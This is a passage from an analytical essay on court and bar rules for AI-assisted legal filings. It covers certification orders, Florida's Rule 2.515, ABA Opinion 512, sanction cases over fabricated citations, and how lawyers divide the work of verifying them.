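| Federal court in Kansas, January 2026 | Verify everything that AI drafted or helped with; disclose AI use only if the court asks | Striking, fines, disciplinary referral, disqualification of counsel, filing restrictions or dismissal |
| Judge Berger, federal court in Jacksonville, April 2026 | Certify on every filing that no AI was used or that a person reviewed the AI text | Striking without leave to amend; for repeated failures, dismissal, default or referral to the licensing authority |
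| Judge Broderick, federal court in Manhattan, October 2025 | Disclose AI use in preparing a filing; certify a check of anything AI drafted | Striking, sanctions or other remedies |
| Judge Santini, Texas state court, April 2026 | Name the AI programs and swear that the filing contains no misstatements of law | The judge ignores a filing without the statement; a violation can end the party's case |

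The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (“AI”) in Preparing Court Filings* creates the least paperwork. It requires everyone to verify their filings but doesn't require a routine certificate. The court can still order a party in any case to swear which tool they used, which passages it generated, and that they personally verified each authority. Judges can therefore reserve this requirement for filers who have given them reason for concern.

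Judge Berger requires a certificate at the end of every filing, including those prepared without AI. Someone must confirm that the cited authorities are real and that the filing describes them accurately, so the check covers misdescribed cases as well as invented ones. But a lawyer who files twenty papers in a case will paste the same paragraph into each, and the confirmation can become automatic. The FAA warns pilots against answering a checklist with a generic "checked" for much the same reason.

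Broderick (2025), in *Individual Rules & Practices in Civil Cases*, distinguishes between preparing a filing and drafting it. Anyone who uses generative AI in preparation must disclose it, but they must certify that a check was done only if AI did some of the drafting. On that wording, a lawyer who asks ChatGPT for cases and then writes the brief unaided has to disclose but not certify. This gap is awkward because the invented cases in *Mata* came from research.

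The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's model form, *Certificate Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, partly closes this gap. Anyone who used AI "in preparing" a filing ticks one of three boxes to say that they reviewed the filing, that someone under their supervision did, or that nobody did, which is marked on the form as a violation. The form also has three blank lines for describing the steps taken to verify the authorities and facts, which Judge Cronan's rule also requires.

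Broderick exempts information gathered with AI built into legal search engines such as Westlaw, so lawyers don't have to report tools they use every day. But those tools also make mistakes. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) mentions filings that reached a federal court in October 2026, whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Rule 11 still applied to that author, but a certificate with this exemption would not have required the author to report the tool.

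Texas Courts' *Standing Order on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, signed by Judge Santini, by contrast lists Westlaw and Lexis products as examples of generative AI. Filers who use any such program must include a prescribed sworn statement, word for word and in bold type. The penalties include "death penalty sanctions", a Texas term for sanctions that end a party's case. Santini may also demand a lawyer's invoices and time logs to see whether the client paid for work the lawyer skipped. A filer at fault may have to attach highlighted copies of every cited case to future filings.

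The basic flaw in his sworn statement is that the filer must swear that the document contains no misstatements of law. Filers can honestly swear that they have read a case, but not that they are right about it, because opposing lawyers regularly disagree about the law in good faith and one of them usually turns out to be wrong.

A federal judge in Orlando requires filers who used AI to swear that "I personally read every case" (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is better than the rule of Judge Berger, who sits in the same district and accepts a review by "another human". A lawyer with cases before both judges has to follow two different rules.

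A few courts go further and ban AI for most purposes. According to Yeary, the federal court in western North Carolina requires a certificate that nobody used AI for research, apart from AI built into traditional legal research tools. Two federal judges in Ohio prohibit using AI to prepare any filing, though at least one exempts search engines and Microsoft's office software.

### Florida's Rule 2.515

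In January 2026 the state courts in Miami-Dade and Broward, Florida's two largest judicial circuits, began requiring anyone who used generative AI to disclose it on the filing and certify that they had verified the contents. Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings* reproduces both certificates, which differ in wording and scope. Other circuits issued their own orders.

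On 28 May the Supreme Court of Florida replaced them all by amending Rule 2.515, which sets out what a signature on a court filing means. Since 15 June, each signer represents four things:

- They have read the document.
- To the best of their knowledge, information and belief, there are good grounds to support it.
- They are not filing it to cause delay.
- "The legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited."

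Only the last of these is new. It applies to lawyers and to people who represent themselves.

In the Florida rule, the phrase about the signer's knowledge and belief qualifies the statement about good grounds, but not the one about authorities. A lawyer who sincerely believes an invented case is real has therefore still made a false representation, as the rule is worded. A judge may impose sanctions without a request from the other side, after giving the signer notice and a chance to be heard. The text does not require bad faith, whereas Judge Castel had to find it before he could punish the lawyers in *Mata*. Sanctions are discretionary, so a judge can excuse a mistyped page number.

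The court adopted the rule because of AI, but the rule does not mention AI, so nobody has to decide whether a grammar checker or a search engine's summary counts as AI. The rule also covers people who don't know where a citation came from, such as the English barrister Forey and the lawyers in *Lexos* who signed a colleague's work. They need to know only whether the case is real, which they can check.

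Rothermich (2026), a Missouri state judge, takes a similar approach in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Missouri Rules of Procedural Conduct*. The judge does not ask for disclosure but will strike any pleading that cites fictitious cases and schedule a hearing on whether the filer should pay legal fees.

Florida's phrase "accurately cited" is less clear. It plainly rules out a wrong volume number, but it may not rule out a correct citation to a case that the brief misdescribes. Texas has proposed broader wording, under which signers would represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, according to Demir. The difference could matter a great deal, because 933 of the 2,203 court matters (42%) in a public tracker that Demir cites involved a real authority that did not support the claim. Florida judges might address those errors through the requirement of good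 grounds, but that requirement depends on what the signer believed.

In a separate order on the same day, the Supreme Court of Florida barred the state's courts from imposing any AI disclosure or certification requirements of their own. It called the local orders reasonable but said they had created a patchwork. Courts may still warn people about AI and the penalties for inaccurate filings. The order doesn't bind federal judges, so a lawyer in Jacksonville must still certify AI use before Judge Berger but not in state court.

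The new representation is also easy to miss, because signing the filing is enough to make it, and someone filing without a lawyer may sign without having read Rule 2.515.

### Do certificates add anything to Rule 11?

Many critics say that AI certificates repeat what a signature already certifies under Rule 11. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* made this argument in 2023 and also criticized the orders as vague. For example, Judge Baylson in Pennsylvania required disclosure of any use of artificial intelligence, which could include the grammar checker Grammarly. The article recommends public notices or court-wide rules, adopted after public comment, instead of separate orders from each judge.

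Some judges have come to see disclosure orders as unnecessary. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that Judge Fuentes in Illinois issued one in June 2023 and withdrew it about a year later, after finding it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome.

Orders can also put the duty on the wrong person. A California judge requires the lead trial lawyer to verify AI-generated content personally. In Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, the law professor Maura Grossman objects that in big cases the lead lawyer doesn't usually check the citations. She also thinks some lawyers will avoid AI to escape the requirements.

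In *Between hype and fear*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, explains why she has issued no order on AI-assisted filings. She cannot judge whether a filing is accurate from knowing that a lawyer used AI, and a certificate may make the filing look more reliable than it is. Lawyers had also told her that they struggled to keep track of different judges' overlapping rules. In guidance she published instead, she tells lawyers to check their work, protect confidential information and take responsibility for what they submit.

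*Perez v. Evans*, a 2025 case in Manhattan, supports her point about disclosure. The law firm Ropes & Gray, which tracks AI rulings, describes a filing in which a plaintiff without a lawyer stated seventeen times that he was using ChatGPT. The filing still contained invented citations and quotations. Judge Broderick declined to punish him, partly because he had been open about using ChatGPT. Broderick's own rule, which took effect five weeks later, requires certification as well as disclosure.

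The best argument for the orders is that they tell people something they may not know. The Orlando judge wrote that the certificate was meant to ensure every filer's "inescapable recognition" of their duties under Rule 11. The judge also pointed out that a filing that took little effort to produce can take a court a long time to check.

This argument is fairly weak for lawyers, who have seen three years of headlines about fake cases, but much stronger for people without a lawyer. They accounted for 803 of the 1,345 incidents one tracker had recorded by April 2026, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). Liu and colleagues report that courts have found these litigants are often unaware that AI can invent a case. They are more likely to notice a certificate they have to complete than a sentence in Rule 11.

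The notice may not change what they do. A "Verify" prompt did not help Skitka's students, but an explanation helped somewhat. This suggests that the certificate should explain that AI programs invent cases that look real, and list free places to look up cases.

Certificates can also make sanctions easier to impose. A person who swears to have read a case that doesn't exist has made a false statement, so the judge doesn't need to decide what a reasonable inquiry would have involved. Santini's order states that filers are on notice and can't plead ignorance later. A judge can strike a filing that lacks the certificate without deciding whether anyone acted in bad faith.

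The drawback is that an honest party can have a motion denied over its wording. The Orlando order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepts only the exact wording, and the judge may deny a motion that lacks it, though the party can refile. The order also gave the parties ten days to withdraw earlier filings that might have broken Rule 11. This provision is worth copying because it gives a lawyer who is uneasy about an old brief a good reason to recheck it before anyone else does.

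The concern about side disputes in the *Texas Lawbook* article was realistic. Yeary, who writes for defence lawyers, calls the orders "litigation tools" and advises readers to study their opponents' certificates for grounds to seek sanctions. Some of those disputes will waste time, but they give opposing lawyers another reason to check the citations.

On balance, the critics are right about certificates that only repeat the duty to be accurate, but they are less persuasive about forms like Broderick's, because Rule 11 does not require signers to write down what they did.

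### The Colorado ruling on compelled disclosure

In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, a man suing a non-profit organisation argued that judges have no power to demand these statements, and asked the federal court in Colorado to set aside its standing order on AI. The order apparently at issue requires every filing to state whether generative AI was used and to carry the signature of everyone who helped draft it. Hessert said that this compelled him to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. He also claimed that it violated due process and equal protection, intruded on his confidential preparation for the case, and amounted to legislating from the bench.

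Judge Nina Wang rejected all of these arguments as meritless in April 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Courts already require lawyers to state word counts, include tables of contents and disclose who paid for certain briefs, and nobody treats those rules as censorship. A rule that made lawyers express a viewpoint, such as by reciting the Pledge of Allegiance in their briefs, might be different.

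That seems right, although the ruling is brief and does not bind other judges. It also does not settle whether disclosure is useful. Dominguez Braswell, who sits in the same court as Wang, thinks disclosure does little good.

### Proposals to require links or copies

National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* argues that certification orders "change paperwork, not practice". It proposes that every citation in an electronic filing should have a working hyperlink to the authority on an official website or in a reputable legal database. A lawyer who tries to link an invented case will find nothing to link to and discover the problem before the judge does. The links also save the judge's staff from searching for each case.

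The idea has a precedent in New York State, where the commercial courts in 2020 began requiring links to documents already on a case's electronic docket, and allowed judges to require links to legal authorities too.

A link is better evidence of a check than a signature, because anyone can click on it. But it proves only that something exists at the address. If an invented case name is paired with a real citation, the link will work, and someone will have to read the page to find the error. Links also would not expose the real but misdescribed cases that make up much of the tracker. The proposal acknowledges this last limitation.

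The model rule's exemptions are a bigger problem. The rule would not apply to people without lawyers unless a judge ordered otherwise. This exemption is understandable, since many of them can't afford a legal database, but it would leave out the group that files most of the invented citations courts catch. Lawyers could also opt out by certifying that their office technology made compliance an undue burden.

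A related proposal would make lawyers file a copy of every case they cite. The court's filing system would compare the copies with the citations and reject any filing with a case missing. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) claims that an invented case could never pass, because it would have no text. But when Judge Castel ordered copies of the decisions in *Mata*, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had made up. To catch this, the system would have to fetch each case from a trusted database itself, which would make filing copies unnecessary.

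### Why nobody knows whether the orders work

No published study appears to have tested whether court orders on AI reduce the number of false citations. Both National Law Review articles cite the continued rise in known cases nationally as evidence that the orders have failed. The more recent article reports over 1,500 cases in the United States in three years, more than 650 of them in the first months of 2026.

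A rise in cases doesn't show that the orders failed, because nobody knows how many cases there would have been without them. If the number of AI-assisted filings tripled while the orders halved the share with invented citations, the number of filings with invented citations would still rise by 50%. The national figures also combine courts that have orders with courts that don't. For the same reasons, nobody can credit the orders with the fall in new cases during 2026.

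Comparing courts with and without orders would be better but could still mislead. A judge may adopt an order because fake citations have already turned up in that court, so courts with orders could look worse from the start. Judges who write orders may also look harder for fake citations and so find more. Liu and colleagues come closest to useful evidence. They found that filings with invented citations were still increasing from year to year, but they did not sort the filings by whether an order applied.

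Researchers could test whether court orders on AI work, because federal courts usually assign cases to judges at random and judges in the same district often have different rules on AI. They could take a random sample of filings before judges with and without an order and check every citation in the same way. Random assignment would make the two sets of cases similar, and checking every citation would keep the results from depending on how suspicious each judge is.

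The main difficulty in comparing filings before judges with and without an order is that lawyers may not change their habits from one judge to the next. Esquire Solutions says that many firms now put an AI certificate in every relevant filing, regardless of court. If so, the orders would also affect filings before judges who have not issued one, and the comparison would understate the orders' effect.

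Florida offers another way to test whether compulsory disclosure prevents errors. On 15 June 2026, Miami-Dade and Broward replaced compulsory disclosure with the new Rule 2.515. The rule also took effect that day in any circuits that had no local order to replace. If disclosure had been preventing errors, filings in Miami-Dade and Broward should have got worse compared with filings in those circuits.

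### Disclosure rules and free case law in Canada

Canadian courts acted within weeks of *Mata*, and the first two asked only for disclosure. In June 2023 the Court of King's Bench of Manitoba directed that court materials prepared with AI must indicate how it was used. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* recounts that three days later the Supreme Court of Yukon told anyone relying on AI for research or submissions to name the tool and its purpose. As described, neither direction asks filers to certify that they checked the AI's output.

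Canada's larger advantage is that checking costs nothing. CanLII, a non-profit database run by the federation of the country's law societies, gives free access to judgments from all Canadian courts and is generally complete for cases since 2001. An Ontario tribunal observed that finding out whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues point out that American courts can't assume such easy access. The official federal system charges by the page, the free archives have gaps, and a commercial search can cost up to $100.

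A duty to verify is much fairer when everyone has the means to carry it out. American courts could probably help people without lawyers more by opening up their records than by requiring another certificate.

### Rules for judges and their staff

Judges are responsible for only a few of the known incidents. The tracker cited in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* listed 16 such cases by April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, publicly criticised two judges over faulty rulings.

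Several court systems now regulate their own use of AI. New York's state courts adopted an interim policy in October 2025, which Ropes & Gray summarise. Judges and staff must complete training and may use only approved programs, such as Microsoft's Copilot. They must review AI-generated content closely for accuracy and bias. They may not use AI to make judicial decisions or put confidential material into a program that isn't private. California requires its courts to adopt policies that deal with invented output, according to Demir. Judge Santini's court may not use generative AI to draft orders.

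The ban on AI in decision-making is harder to apply than it sounds, because AI can affect a decision without making it. Dominguez Braswell thinks judges can properly use AI to organise large records and spot inconsistencies. But a judge who relies on a summary that leaves out an important document may decide the case differently.

Outsiders also can't easily see whether a judge's staff followed the policy. Lawyers before Judge Broderick may have to describe how they verified their citations, but judges don't normally attach such a statement to their own orders. The losing party has a strong motive to check an order, but may be unable to without a lawyer or a legal database. Courts could make checking easier by linking to free copies of the cases they cite in their orders, which would also make their staff look up each case before the judge signs.

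## Bar guidance and the division of checking duties among lawyers

Several lawyers may work on a brief before one of them signs it. Court rules on AI mostly concern the signer, but rules of professional conduct apply to every lawyer who worked on the brief. American states enforce the conduct rules through their power to license lawyers.

Most states base their conduct rules for lawyers on model rules written by the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national association. In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how the model rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets rules that states enforce.

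### What Opinion 512 asks of lawyers

Under the duty of competence, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their AI tool can and can't do, though they don't have to become experts. They also have to check its output. The committee's central point is that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal work may need less checking than a general chatbot, particularly if the lawyer's experience gives good reason to trust it, and brainstorming may need less than legal analysis.

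The committee gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer would not necessarily have to read all the others.

Checking a sample of an AI tool's summaries is a sensible way to handle thousands of contracts, but a small sample can't rule out a substantial error rate. A lawyer who checks 20 randomly chosen summaries and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the tool gets fewer than about 14% of its summaries wrong. After 100 summaries without an error, the figure is about 3%. An error rate that low might be acceptable in a first sort through a company's contracts, but not in a brief. If each of 30 citations had a 2% chance of being wrong, the brief would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one bad citation.

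The committee is stricter about court papers. The duty of candour forbids lawyers to mislead a court, so before filing they must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors. These include misstatements of law or fact, misleading arguments and failure to mention controlling authority (law the court must follow). Finding an omitted case takes some independent research, which is more work than most descriptions of "checking the citations" suggest.

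Candour also matters after a mistake comes to light. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal prosecutor whose filing contained fabricated quotations. When the court asked for an explanation, he said a draft had been filed by mistake and didn't mention that he had used AI. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly and intentionally violated his duty of candour.

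Managers and supervisors have a duty of supervision even if they never see the draft. Managers must set a clear policy on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts, including training, to ensure that lawyers and other staff meet their professional obligations when they use it. A firm that meets this duty can therefore still file a false citation.

The committee says lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they actually spend. A lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering the information for a pleading into an AI program may bill for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft. If AI makes the work much faster, charging the usual flat fee may be unreasonable.

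LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* calls the opinion a mixed bag and argues that it gets fees wrong. Under a flat fee, every hour of checking reduces the lawyer's profit, which gives the lawyer a reason to hurry the review. Having to lower the fee because AI wrote the draft strengthens that incentive, so a reduced fee is fair only if it still covers a proper check.

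### State bars and the English regulators

Florida's bar had already said in Ethics Opinion 24-1, from January 2024, that lawyers must supervise AI as they would a nonlawyer assistant, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515*. AI output needs at least as much scrutiny as a junior associate's work.

Comparing AI to a junior associate is useful but somewhat overstates AI's reliability. A junior associate may misread a case but will rarely invent one, and can explain where they found it. A partner who skims an AI draft as they would a trusted associate's work is probably checking too little.

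Mills recommends that a second lawyer or an experienced paralegal independently review the citations in every AI-assisted filing, and thinks Florida's professional standards effectively require this. The recommendation is good advice for a firm, but it can hardly be a general requirement, because many lawyers work alone.

California's Court of Appeal went further than the ABA in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). It fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief full of invented quotations and held that the lawyer responsible for a filing must personally read and verify every citation in it, whatever its source. The State Bar of California has since proposed changes to its conduct rules that would make the duty to verify AI output explicit. In New York, the City Bar's Formal Opinion 2024-5 largely agrees with the ABA.

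In *Ayinde*, the High Court told the separate regulators of England's solicitors and barristers that guidance alone was not enough. It held that the duty to check AI research falls both on lawyers who do it themselves and on those who rely on someone else's, just as it would if they relied on a trainee's work. It also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that judges in future cases would ask whether they had. A senior lawyer who did not work on a draft may therefore have to explain what they did to prevent errors in it.

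In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority applied something like the ABA's tool-and-task approach when it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help people recover small debts. Named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work. The system cannot propose case law, which the regulator considers a high-risk area for language models, so the firm doesn't have to rely on someone noticing an invented case.

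### Who checks a shared brief

Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a case that shows how a check can be missed when several lawyers work on a brief. A partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT to write part of the brief, which cited a case that did not exist. She knew other partners would review her work, and they did. The lead counsel told the judge that the citation was only one of 58, and that he didn't consider reviewing the cases part of his final review.

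The drafter expected the reviewers to catch mistakes, and the lead counsel assumed the citations were already sound, so each of them could hold someone else responsible. A firm could prevent this by deciding, before anyone starts writing, who will check the citations.

The drafter is usually best placed to make the first check. They know which passages came from AI and have the research in front of them, so they can check each case as they add it. A later reviewer has to reconstruct all this from the finished text. But the drafter is also most likely to believe the argument, which is a good reason for somebody else to check again.

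The conduct rules require a supervising partner to make reasonable efforts. The partner doesn't normally have to repeat the whole check, but should at least ask whether anyone used AI and who opened the cited cases. In *Lexos*, the Kansas patent case, nobody asked the drafter either question. A partner who also signs the brief takes on more responsibility, because Rule 11 then applies to them personally.

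The signer's duty is "nondelegable", but courts don't agree on what that means in practice. Judge Berger in Florida accepts a certificate that "another human" reviewed the AI text, while the California court expects the responsible lawyer to have read every case. In most places the signer can probably let others help with the work but remains answerable if they fail. A signer who relies on a colleague's check therefore needs to know what the colleague did, because "the citations have been checked" could mean that someone read every case or only that someone corrected the punctuation.

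### A signer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee

Richard Rollo of Richards, Layton & Finger, a prominent Delaware firm, knew far more about AI than most lawyers whom courts have sanctioned. He chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and helped train his colleagues. He was leading a test of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to draft and condense arguments for a brief. According to Brinsa, he gave the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal. He then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

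The case was a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles the state's corporate disputes. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, sets out what happened next:

- **22 January 2026.** Rollo's side filed the brief.
- **27 January.** The other side reported false citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions.
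- **28 January.** Rollo admitted that he had used AI without verifying the citations, and attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review. He filed a corrected brief, which removed quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.
- **29 January.** He complained that his opponents should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court, and insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments.

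One of those authorities was *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*. The corrected brief still cited it for the idea that people who manage a company nearly always have a financial stake in its success. The decision concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain that idea. Removing the quotation marks had made the error harder to find, because a reader could no longer catch it by searching the decision for the quoted words.

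On 1 July Will ordered Rollo and his firm to explain why she should not sanction them. She wrote that a lawyer cannot meet the duties of candour and reasonable inquiry by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". She also rejected the complaint about etiquette, because there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer has given a court false citations.

Her questions would make a good checklist for any firm. Rollo had to say who had written the prompts, how the output got into the brief, what instructions the paralegal had received and whether any lawyer had compared the cited text with its source. He also had to say whether the paralegal's corrections had reached the final version. That last question is easy to overlook. A citation check covers only the version the checker saw, so if someone later uses AI to shorten an argument, the new wording needs another check.

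Chancery's version of Rule 11 makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. Since July 2025 the firm had told its staff to have an experienced lawyer check that anything an AI tool produced was accurate and complete, and it had trained over 200 of them in AI ethics. Brinsa reports that the vice chancellor, in her ruling of 13 November, treated these safeguards as exceptional circumstances and did not hold the firm jointly responsible. She ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself but did not require him to take an ethics course, since he had already taken several and taught the subject.

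The decision gives firms a good reason to adopt a policy and train their staff. But this firm's policy had a gap, because Rollo was an experienced lawyer and so could review his own AI-assisted work. The junior attorney and the paralegal were also in a weak position to challenge the firm's in-house AI expert, much as first officers find it hard to challenge a captain. A better policy would require someone other than the AI's user to confirm the check, and would give that reviewer authority to stop the filing.

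A New York judge divided the cost differently in early 2026. Mealey's *N.Y. Justice Says AI Train Has Arrived For Lawyers* (2026) reports that he fined two lawyers $1,000 each for a brief with nonexistent cases and quotations, and ordered their firm to pay the opposing firm $8,000 for the work of responding. Making a firm pay for the harm to its opponents seems fair even if its policies were good, since the opponents had no say in them.

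Rollo's one-day correction also suggests that the lawyer who made the error may not be the best person to fix it. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes another lawyer, in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, who kept using flawed research methods and failing to check his citations after his opponents reported 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations. In a decision from the New York State courts, a lawyer who had apologised for inaccurate citations asked to withdraw her papers and have a colleague at her firm submit new ones. Having a colleague redo the papers is a sound idea, because the colleague has less reason to defend the original argument and is more likely to go back to the cases.

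### Local counsel and the last-minute brief

Local counsel are in a harder position than other signers because they may have little say in the argument. Courts agree that local counsel must check what they sign, but disagree about how severely to punish those who don't.

In a typical 2025 case in the U.S. District Court in Florida, the visiting lawyer used AI to write a response containing an invented citation, both lawyers signed it, and the local counsel filed it without looking the citation up. In *Withers*, the Mississippi judge fined the local counsel on both sides, removed them from the case, and referred them to the bar authorities, according to Reason's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides*.

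Other judges have been more lenient. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania fined the New York lawyer who had drafted a brief, but did not fine her local co-counsel. It told both lawyers to send the decision and their updated AI policies to local legal organisations, and asked those organisations to share them with their members. The embarrassment may well have a greater effect than a small fine, and other lawyers at least learn something from the case.

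A federal magistrate judge in Delaware reached a similar result in November 2026, finding that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief containing authorities invented by AI, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge fined two of them $3,000 each and did not fine the third, the local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

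The magistrate judge was right to keep the breach separate from the penalty. If late delivery excused the breach, a team could remove local counsel's duty to check by sending every brief an hour before the deadline. A lighter penalty is also reasonable when others left the lawyer too little time, particularly if he doesn't try to shift the blame.

Still, predictable late delivery is a weak excuse for not checking. The local counsel in *Lexos* also received the briefs on the day they were due. Looking up 30 citations at five minutes each takes two and a half hours, which is often possible on the same day. If it isn't, local counsel can ask the court for more time or refuse to sign. Both are awkward when a client is about to miss a deadline, so local counsel would do better to agree at the start of a case that they won't file anything they receive less than, say, two working days before it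 is due.

### Does checking use up the time that AI saves?

Reading every authority that an AI tool cites may take as much time as the tool saved. Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar at the University of Auckland, calls this the "verification-value paradox" in a 2025 paper of that name. He argues that AI programs have no direct connection to reality and that users can't see how the programs reach their answers. Lawyers have overriding duties to be honest and not to mislead the court, so the more work they give to AI, the more output they have to verify by hand. Yuvaraj concludes that the net value of AI to lawyers will often be negligible.

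A simple example, with made-up but plausible figures, shows when he would be right. Suppose a lawyer needs 20 hours to research and write a brief with 30 authorities. With AI, prompting and editing take 4 hours. Reading the relevant part of each authority takes 20 minutes, or 10 hours in all. Each authority that turns out to be false or unsuitable takes another hour to replace. If *e* is the share that need replacing, then

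hours saved = 20 − 4 − 10 − 30*e* = 6 − 30*e*

The table compares this with a tool that links to the right passage and so halves the reading time.

| Share of authorities that need replacing | Hours saved at 20 minutes per authority | Hours saved at 10 minutes per authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 11 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 0 | 5 |
| 25% | −1.5 | 3.5 |

At 20 minutes per authority, the lawyer breaks even when one in five needs replacing. GPT-3.5 invented about a quarter of its citations in Liu and colleagues' tests, so using it for this brief would have wasted time. The newest model they tested invented 6.57%, which would save about four hours. The saving is probably smaller, because that percentage excludes real cases that don't support the argument, which the lawyer would also have to replace.

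Yuvaraj's argument therefore depends on the error rate and on how long each check takes. It was strong for early chatbots and is weaker for better tools. It also risks counting all the reading as extra work created by AI, although a careful lawyer working without AI would have read the cases too, as part of the original 20 hours. AI saves time on searching and writing. The saving looks much larger if the lawyer also skips the reading, which was never legitimate.

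Better models don't shorten the reading, though. Even with no errors, the lawyer in the example spends 10 of the 14 remaining hours checking. As errors become rarer, most of that time will seem wasted, and lawyers will be tempted to read less. Opinion 512 partly allows this, since good experience with a tool can justify less checking. This is risky for court papers, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and a few error-free briefs are weak evidence that the next one will be error-free.

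Links are a better way to save time because they speed up the check without making it optional. But Mills warns that links supplied by an AI tool can lead to wrong or nonexistent pages, so a lawyer should find each case in a legal database. A link to the exact passage also encourages the lawyer to read only that passage. In the dermatology experiment, doctors often abandoned a correct answer after judging that a source supported the AI's wrong one. The lawyer may have needed some of the 10 minutes saved on each authority to read the surrounding pages.

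Skipping the check also shifts work to other people. At $300 an hour, the $8,000 that the New York firm had to pay its opponents equals about 27 hours of work, nearly three times the 10 hours of reading in the example. Opponents don't always find the errors first. In *Disruptive Resources v. Ballistic Barrier Products*, a Delaware patent case before Judge Choe-Groves, the plaintiff's lawyer himself disclosed that AI had put multiple errors into a joint brief, which contains both sides' arguments. The court then had to deal with those errors.

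Lawyers may not be able to avoid the problem by refusing to use AI. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that a British legal taskforce warned in July 2026 that lawyers could face liability for declining to use it, and that companies' legal departments, which use AI heavily themselves, expect outside lawyers to keep up. Opinion 512 allows lawyers to charge for the time they spend reading the cases, so clients who want the savings from AI should expect those hours on the bill.

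## Applying the pilot monitoring role to AI-written documents

Clients who pay for hours of checking will want the checking to catch errors, and the airline cockpit is an obvious place to look for a way to organize it. Software companies already use the cockpit term "co-pilot" for AI tools. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, by two Microsoft researchers, recommends the term because a co-pilot takes direction from the pilot, who makes the critical decisions and has final responsibility.

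The word "copilot" correctly ranks the AI tool below its user but misdescribes how they divide the work. When a lawyer asks an AI tool for a brief and then reads the result, the tool is doing the flying and the lawyer is the pilot monitoring (PM). Calling the tool a copilot can hide from users that they have taken the less engaging job. Pilots in Casner and Schooler's study reported off-task thoughts about twice as often when they were monitoring. The Microsoft researchers warn that automation turns people into monitors and that people are very poor at monitoring.

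### What carries over from the cockpit

| Cockpit feature | Equivalent for an AI-written brief | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| One PM at every moment | One named reviewer who did not prompt the AI | Yes, except for people who work alone |
| Limits that trigger a challenge | Written conditions, such as a quotation that doesn't match its source | Partly, because nothing on the page shows the deviation |
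| Scripted callouts | A written entry for each citation | Yes, if a person has to answer them |
| Authority to take control | Power to hold back the filing | Yes, and more easily than in flight |
| Protected time | A fixed gap between final draft and deadline | Yes |
| Simulator training with faults | Planted errors | Yes, with precautions |

Naming one monitor is simple. Whoever prompts the AI is responsible for the draft, and one other person checks it. Lawyers who work alone can't do this, but they can at least wait until the next morning to check the citations.

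Limits are the hardest feature to transfer. A PM can see that an aircraft is 20 knots too fast because an instrument shows the speed, but in a brief, an invented case looks just like a real one. That is how the local counsel in *Lexos* could read two briefs in full and notice nothing. The reviewer has to open the source before any limit can apply. Workable limits are then easy to write. The reviewer challenges a citation if the case isn't in a legal database, if the quoted words aren't on the cited page, or if no passage supports the sentence in the brief. A firm could also decide to return the whole brief if it contains one invented case, since a drafter who let one through probably didn't check the other citations.

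A firm could also set a limit like the rule that crews must abandon an unstabilized approach. It could require someone to open every cited source at least two working days before the deadline. If any source is still unchecked by then, the team would cut the passages that rely on it or ask for more time. In Dismukes and Berman's study, most crews with unstabilized approaches landed anyway, so a partner who is keen to file shouldn't decide whether to waive the rule.

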